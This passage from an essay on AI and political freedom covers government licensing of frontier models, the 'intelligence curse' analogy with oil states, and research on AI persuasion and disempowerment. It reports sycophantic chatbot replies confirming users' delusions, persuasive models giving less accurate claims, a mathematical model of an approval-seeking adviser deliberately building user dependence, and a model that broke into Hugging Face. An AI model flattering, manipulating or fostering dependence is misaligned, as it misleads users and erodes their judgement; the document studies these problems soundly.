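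OpenAI soon had a similar experience. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained that even a short delay is a serious threat because developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). Officials who can shorten that period have power over a company even if they never refuse a release.

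The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October), also calls it de facto licensing and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers. This is close to what republican theorists mean by domination, since the companies depend on the goodwill of officials whose rules the public can't read. It is also the critics' best evidence, although the administration had repeatedly dismissed talk of AI catastrophe and acted instead out of fear of hacking and foreign rivals.

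Congress may replace this arrangement with a published law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force | Government access for up to 30 days, under secret criteria |
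| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any such choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for later governments. The events of June lend weight to this warning, but they happened without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one doesn't remove the danger. A law with published thresholds, deadlines and appeals to a court would give a company more protection than Anthropic had on 12 June, though a badly written one could make the government's discretion permanent.

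### A few companies or everyone

Supporters of regulation reply that auditing three or four companies is nothing like making everybody wear a camera, because the auditor learns about the companies' models and security, and most people lose no privacy. They add that power also concentrates when governments do nothing. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, which warns about regulatory capture as strongly as Andreessen does, describes how large AI companies attract more users, collect more data and extend their lead. In the Bloomberg interview, Sacks himself called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, and they reached that position before the United States had any licensing system. Secrecy inside such companies would also help anyone planning an AI-enabled coup.

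The reply holds as long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centres. If the cost of training a model of given ability fell to a third every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17,000 in ten years. Rules for a few companies would then no longer control dangerous AI, and governments would have to rely on society's defences or start regulating ordinary computers. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that regulating AI chips need not be dystopian, but suggests that in such a world the chips in phones and laptops would probably be modified so that they couldn't train AI. One reader answered that this was what frightened him, because he didn't want anyone else to control what he did on his own computer.

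Downloadable models make the problem much more immediate, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework exempts such models. Some of the best are Chinese. The exemption protects people's freedom to use and modify AI, but it means that the strictest American controls fall on companies whose rivals may soon give away similar models.

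American courts would also limit the government's power to regulate AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate downloadable models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. When American officials censored films, the courts required them to decide quickly and to justify a ban before a judge. The same rules would have made it much harder to withdraw Anthropic's models without explaining why.

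## Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

A court ruling restrains a government only if the government would lose something by ignoring it, such as its officials' cooperation or its citizens' votes. The arguments about gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both rest on a broader premise, that governments and companies treat people well largely because they depend on people's labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues apply this premise to the economy, culture and the state, and Davidson and colleagues apply it to the soldiers and officials whose help a coup now needs.

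The premise has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an institution that needs nothing from people, or from anyone who would defend them, has almost no chance of treating them well for long. In the weak form, the chance is lower without this dependence but may still be good. If the strong form is true, full automation will sooner or later end human freedom, whatever laws people pass beforehand. If only the weak form is true, automation removes one support for freedom, and whether freedom survives depends on the others.

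Treating people well can mean keeping them fed and healthy, or letting them choose who governs. The evidence on these two is quite different.

### When need led to coercion

Neither form implies that dependence guarantees good treatment. Slaveholders in the American South depended on enslaved people for their wealth, which gave them a reason to hold those people by force. The fourteenth-century plague killed a third or more of Europe's population and made workers scarce across the continent. In England, labourers won higher wages despite Parliament's attempt to stop them in 1351, and serfdom gradually died out. In much of eastern Europe, landlords also badly needed workers, but over the next few centuries they bound peasants to the land.

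The English labourers gained because they could leave for a better offer. So the premise is about leverage, the ability to withhold something an institution needs. AI could weaken people before it replaces them if it makes refusal easier to detect and punish, as facial recognition seems to have done with protest in China.

### Armies, taxes and the vote

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, traces the link between armies and power back to the Bronze Age. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. As mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread and inequality fell. This explanation must be incomplete, since Assyria's kings used large armies with iron weapons to build a brutal empire.

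The modern version of the argument owes a lot to the sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite. Rulers who needed men and money for war had to bargain with the people who supplied them, and some of those bargains grew into parliaments and rights. In Britain, for example, about four in ten men had no vote in 1914. In 1918, after four years of mass warfare, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19 and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

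But the exceptions are large. Britain's 1918 voting law left out women in their twenties, though many of them had made the army's shells. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. The Soviet Union mobilised over 30 million soldiers in the same war but held no competitive national election until 1989. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Swiss men did compulsory military service for generations before agreeing in 1971 to let women vote in national elections.

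The evidence from taxation is similarly mixed. English kings called parliaments because they needed money, and American colonists rebelled over taxes they had no part in approving. Yet residents of Washington, D.C., pay federal taxes and have no voting member of Congress.

Military service and taxes seem to have given excluded groups a strong argument for the vote and a good moment to press it, but they did not determine whether those groups would win. The vote has also outlasted the need for conscripts, which helped to create it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither then took the vote away from men. This is encouraging, but both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

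### What oil did to governments

States that depend on oil come closer to a real test of the premise, because they need fewer of their people as workers and taxpayers. In 2001 Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that the more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be five years later, after he allowed for income, earlier level of democracy and some other differences. Relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the premise, since farming employs many people and brings governments little easily collected revenue.

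Ross also tested the link through taxes, the one that matters most for AI. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Most of the effect must have come through other routes, perhaps generous public spending or well-funded armies.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, rejected the link between oil and authoritarianism. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because it has failed to build any other industry. Using data from 1800 to 2006 and models that compare each country with its own past, Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to obstruct democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had been unaffected or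 had benefited.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then nearly all oil exporters in the developing world nationalised their industries, and the money went to governments.

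The timing fits this explanation. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The rate was five times as high if only countries with at least $500 worth of oil per person count as producers. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that countries without oil had moved further and faster in the same years.

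If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980. These averages are better evidence than the count of 33 because many countries became more democratic in these decades anyway, and only the averages are adjusted for that trend.

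Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the ten years after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. The dependence premise predicts this, but there is another possible explanation. A ruler who runs out of money can no longer pay for the army's loyalty, and may fall even if taxpayers have gained no leverage.

Researchers still disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on political rights or civil liberties. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a real negative association between oil and democracy overall, though it varied widely by region and by a country's institutions. Taken together, this research supports the weak form of the premise, mainly for governments that collect the oil money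 themselves and were not already strong democracies.

### Norway and Oman

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person, and it is one of the freest countries in the world. Long before it found oil, it had honest officials, an active press and a democracy that had been stable since 1905. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* (2019) compares countries that found oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. Drago and Laine report its finding that most countries that found oil became less democratic, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Ross's 2001 estimates also imply that a new oil field does several times as much harm to democracy in a very poor country as in a middle-income one.

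Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive large oil revenues. It is a weaker test of the strong form of the claim, because the Norwegian state has always depended on its people. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, and much of the rest comes from people who work and pay tax. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets a similar share of its revenue, about a third, from mining, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. We can therefore learn little from the share of revenue that comes from a resource unless we also know what kind of government receives it.

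Oil-funded dictatorships also differ from each other. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did.

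Omanis received clinics and schools but no say in who ruled them, and Sultan Qaboos stayed in power until he died in 2020. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong, and it makes hunger look like the main danger, when people in the Gulf have mostly lacked political freedom. A rich government that does not need its people may still look after them to avoid trouble, but it has much less reason to let them replace it.

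### Rights without economic leverage

Some people in democracies keep their rights even though few employers or armies need them. Retired people do little paid work, yet since 2011 British governments have had a policy of raising the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their votes count as much as workers' votes.

A defender of the strong form would say that pensioners get their leverage from other people. They have working children, and most workers expect to retire one day. If a government cancelled elections, pensioners would have to rely on soldiers who refused orders and workers who went on strike. In 1977, disabled Americans occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks to make the government enforce a law against discrimination. They won, with help from a trade union and the Black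 Panthers, who brought them meals. Many disabled people work, but those who can't have relied heavily on such allies.

In 1940 and 1941, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, and its propaganda described them as a burden on everyone else. Relatives and clergy protested, most famously the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen. Hitler officially stopped the programme in August 1941, probably because he did not want to lose Catholics' support during the war. The killing continued in other ways until 1945. The victims had no leverage with the regime, and the people who spoke up for them had only enough to save some of them.

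AI could take economic leverage from everyone at once, leaving nobody with the leverage to help pensioners and disabled people. No society has been in that position, so these cases can't settle whether the strong form is true. They do raise a difficulty for it, though, because the bishop and the union had little to gain and acted out of faith or a sense of fairness. If people with such motives still controlled armies and governments after automation, it might matter much less that nobody needed the public's labour.

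### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine draw on the experience of oil states to argue that governments and companies earning their money from AI will stop investing in people. They call this the intelligence curse. A government that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI.

"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that the curse from AI will be stronger than the resource curse from oil. Oil runs out, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. AI would keep improving and could take over those jobs too. The essay also argues that the ruler of an automated autocracy would probably fear revolt less than the sultan of Oman did, because surveillance and drones could defeat an uprising.

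Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. They want better defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise control. They also want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Drago has had a commercial interest in one of these remedies, having co-founded Workshop Labs to build AI models that serve individual users. The company has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, according to MATS's *Luke Drago*.

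One objection in the LessWrong comments on *The Intelligence Curse* is that the standard story of the resource curse is false. Research on oil justifies some of that doubt, although the evidence for the curse since 1980 is better than the objection suggests. Another objection is that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to get rid of us, so there is little point in worrying about jobs. That follows only if such an AI escapes control, because the intelligence curse is still a problem if the AI obeys its owners.

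A more hopeful objection is that abundance would make generosity cheap. Giving 340 million Americans $50,000 each would cost $17 trillion a year, more than half of the country's present output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, it would cost less than 6% of output. Even rulers who cared slightly about other people might pay that, and they would have less to gain from seizing everyone else's share. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but reply that neither greed nor rivalry between countries has a natural limit.

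### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil does not make people worse at other work, so a government that runs short of it can educate its people, help them start businesses and tax them, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do while it prepares for lower demand. AI that did every job better than people would remove this option, so in this respect the comparison with oil probably understates the danger. Until AI reaches that point, however, a government that neglected its workers would still lose a great deal.

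It also matters who receives the money. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to obstruct democracy when governments took the profits from foreign companies. Private companies now earn most of the money from AI, and a government that taxes them has to bargain with them. The evidence on oil doesn't show whether taxing a handful of AI companies would work more like an income tax or more like selling oil, because Ross's measure of taxation combined taxes on profits with taxes on wages and sales. A national AI project would be much more like a state oil company.

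*Position* argues that governments should tax AI use while they still have a reason to look after people. The timing is sensible, because voters still have the power to demand something in return. But the tax would also make governments less reliant on workers' taxes, which would speed up the change the paper warns about. Voters would need a claim on the revenue that later governments could not easily cancel.

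Ownership of AI could be spread more widely than ownership of an oil field, through shares, public funds or models that people run themselves. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. The dividend is popular but not secure. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

Shares might be harder for a government to take away, but they could lose their value. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth that industry created. People who own part of today's AI companies might miss out on the next source of wealth in the same way. Still, owning something can keep people comfortable for a long time,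 even if it no longer gives them influence. Most of those aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and Britain's kings and queens kept their palaces after they had lost nearly all their power.

### Revenue, turnout and removable governments

The earliest sign that workers are losing leverage may appear in public accounts. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries begin to get their revenue the way oil states do. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of federal revenue in 2024. That figure exaggerates the government's dependence on workers, because individual income tax also covers investment gains, so the share that comes from wages is the better one to watch. A steady fall in that share would show that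 workers were losing leverage, though the contrast between Norway and Congo shows that we couldn't predict from it how governments would use their new freedom.

Turnout is harder to interpret. Countries that are not free can report high turnout, as Equatorial Guinea did in its 2022 presidential election, with a figure of about 98% and an official vote share of about 95% for the president. In a free country, people may stop voting because they are content or because they think it makes no difference. Turnout among people who have lost work to AI would be more informative than the national figure, since the vote may be the main leverage they have left.

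The most direct measure is whether people can remove their government. Botswana gets about a third of its public revenue from diamonds, and one party governed it for 58 years after independence. In 2024 voters removed that party, and the president conceded. If a country lived mostly on AI revenue and still changed its government through elections for several decades, that would be strong evidence against the strong form of the claim.

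A decline in democracy would not by itself confirm the premise, however. Freedom House, which Drago and Laine cite, found that global freedom declined for 19 straight years through 2024, while nearly all governments still depended on human workers. If governments become harder to remove while wages still supply most of their revenue, the main cause is unlikely to be that workers have lost leverage to AI.

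## Are people already handing their judgement to AI?

People could keep their wages, their votes and their power to remove a government, and still lose some freedom by letting software decide how to use them. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 Scientific American essay from an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues that this is a more serious danger than extinction. It says that the more people leave everyday decisions to algorithms, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, the worse they will get at making them. The essay dismissed takeover scenarios partly because the AI of 2023 couldn't plan. That reason is now out of date, but the argument about judgement doesn't depend on it.

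Brian Patrick Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), distinguishes losing a skill from depending on a machine for something no person could ever do. If both became universal, people would still choose their goals but would not know how to reach them. Green calls such people "enslaved masters", after a reading of Hegel in which the master can achieve nothing without the slave. Recommendations and surveillance could then shape those goals too.

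People have always depended on other people's skills, and few feel enslaved by relying on a dentist. Green answers that a dentist understands the job and can explain it, and that we can't assume the same of AI. That is a real difference, but neither essay measures how much judgement people have given up. The loss would also be reversible for as long as people could relearn what they had forgotten.

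### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large attempt to measure disempowerment in conversations with AI. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could falsely tell them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who relies on GPS isn't disempowered by being unable to navigate by the stars.

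The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values or does afterwards, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. A severe rating for beliefs, for example, means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

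| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The more common problem was that Claude agreed too readily, for instance by replying "CONFIRMED" to people who believed someone was persecuting them. It seldom invented falsehoods. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted.

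These rates are low, but many people use chatbots. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, and severe potential for false beliefs were as common as in the Claude sample, about 920,000 people a week would have such a conversation. With ten conversations each, the figure would be about 9 million. Both estimates apply a rate from one week in 2025 to another company's product a year later. The higher one also assumes these conversations are spread randomly among users, but one person may return to the same delusion every day.

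Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. If models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

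Users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. Ratings fell below average when people appeared to regret what they had done, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. This is the study's most troubling result, because a company that trains its models to win approval would get no warning from the ratings of users those models had misled. The states suing OpenAI make a similar complaint about flattery.

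Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which supplied the data, so they had a commercial interest in reassuring results. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which sets out a theory that predicts worrying ones. The study also used Claude to rate Claude's conversations. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation except the severe ones.

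The method can't track people across conversations or show what they do afterwards. It also has no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend who agreed just as readily.

### How far a chatbot can move political views

Experiments on political persuasion have comparison groups because researchers decide at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in Nature by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. The effect was above 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, perhaps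 because fewer people had firm views about it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published in Science, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, whereas giving them personal details about the user added less than one percentage point. With such training, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so this ability may not stay limited to a few large companies.

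The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue using information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up brought no significant gain. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but they also got more of them wrong.

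In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of its arguments rather than special insight into people's minds. Whether listeners suspected a partner of lying had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were false.

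AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. In an experiment comparing AI with human canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with AI increased the average donation per person by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by about 7 pence. But AI's advantage had disappeared when the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

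### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Participants in all these experiments were paid to talk to an AI that tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a company might do in secret. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

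The table puts the main results on a 100-point scale. For Velez and colleagues this means converting from a five-point one.

| Experiment | Average shift | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
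| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | About 12 points | – |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | About 1 point | – |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A brief mention during a chat about something else may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That could limit its influence further, since *Perceived political bias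 in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is partisan.

The tenfold gap somewhat overstates the difference between the two methods, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas most of the hidden arguments had had days or weeks to fade. Among people whose last opening for the topic came within a day of the final survey, the hidden effect was about three times as large, but still well below the open conversation's. A determined company could also train a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. Even so, this is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, and it suggests that a company would struggle to change many minds about a policy without anyone noticing.

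### An adviser that gains from being trusted

Velez and colleagues studied a chatbot that tried to change one opinion. A chatbot might instead make people more willing to take its advice on everything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) gives a mathematical model of how an AI that can only talk could do this.

In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance is the probability that they follow it. The adviser's goal is approval, and people who rely on it more also approve of it more. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. Building dependence lowers approval now but raises it slightly in every later round.

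Oberman's numerical example shows why the length of the relationship matters. A message that builds dependence loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval but raises the person's reliance from zero to 1%, which gains the adviser 0.01 units in each later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. With that discount, the gains total 0.097 units over 15 rounds and 0.102 over 16, so the adviser comes out ahead only if the relationship lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the adviser's best strategy would be to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed the advice about 47% of the time, and then stop.

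A safety test before release would miss this, because every message looks harmless and reliance is still low. A fixed cap on influence would limit how much control people could lose through reliance, but the adviser would still gain by building dependence below the cap. Frequent resets would remove the incentive, because the adviser would never benefit from the dependence it built. However, a reset in the model returns the person's reliance to its starting level, whereas deleting a chatbot's memory wouldn't remove a user's habit of consulting it.

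Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". The person in the model can only obey or ignore the advice. A real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People use much good advice this way. The evidence for the assumptions is mixed. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit the idea that dependence leads to approval. In weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no sign that their chatbot's influence grew over eight weeks, though it wasn't designed to build reliance.

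### Private advice and public decisions

Even if each person relies on AI only a little, the combined effect on collective decisions could be large, because many people may rely on the same few systems. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. If they all follow the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each voter does better than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Even if just 100 of them follow it, the majority's success rate falls to about 87%.

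Real voters are less independent than this, since parties and newspapers already lead many of them into the same mistakes, and many political questions have no right answer. The example still shows that advice can improve each person's decision while making the collective one worse. Several advisers with different faults would do less damage than one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could decide which positions it would argue for.

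So far, few people seem to ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Reliance on AI may affect self-government more through culture, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or through the many decisions people make at work, than through voting advice.

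There is also a good case that advice gives people more control over their lives. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may use a chatbot to understand a letter from a benefits agency and challenge it. That would have been useful to Robodebt's victims. In 2026 Anthropic let Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab run its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. More than half involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what it wrote. The study can't show whether they understood the result well enough to catch a serious mistake.

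AI can also help citizens argue with each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. Chatbots can also explain an election in dozens of languages and at whatever level a voter needs, according to *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, though they can state falsehoods just as fluently.

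Whether such help makes people freer depends partly on whether they could manage without it. Oberman applies Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination to advice, measuring a person's power by what they could still secure if the adviser turned against them. Voters who use a chatbot to understand a ballot measure keep that power if they can check its answer elsewhere, but once they can no longer judge the measure without the chatbot, they depend on whoever writes its instructions, even if those instructions are honest.

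## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument says that talk of human extinction can weaken people's influence over AI by drawing attention and resources away from the harm it already causes. Lennard (2026) made this case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published two days after Amodei's essay. She doesn't claim to know whether Amodei, Altman and Musk believed their own warnings, but argues that either way, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing of the warnings suspicious because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

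In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. This strengthens the argument, because it no longer depends on a conspiracy. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks existential claims can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also thinks such claims hide who is responsible. For example, journalists reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

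Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert adds to this. If reporters mainly ask the people who build AI what to fear, they will hear less from people who study wrongful arrests. In 2023 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics, and that trade secrecy hides some of it.

These critics make three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the public forgets present harms, that policymakers neglect them, and that AI companies gain money and influence.

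### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from articles published in 2023 and 2024. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that these effects distract from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues dispute all four effects.

| Claimed effect | Objection |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, but ChatGPT explains this better |
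| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Their existing wealth and power explain this, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down risks |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

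They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because concern about one danger can increase concern about another. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

The objection about investment is persuasive. The one about legislation is weaker, because a governor can veto a bill only after legislators have spent time on it. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His job is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the objections wrong.

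### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from present harms. The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, while in the second half were American and half were British.

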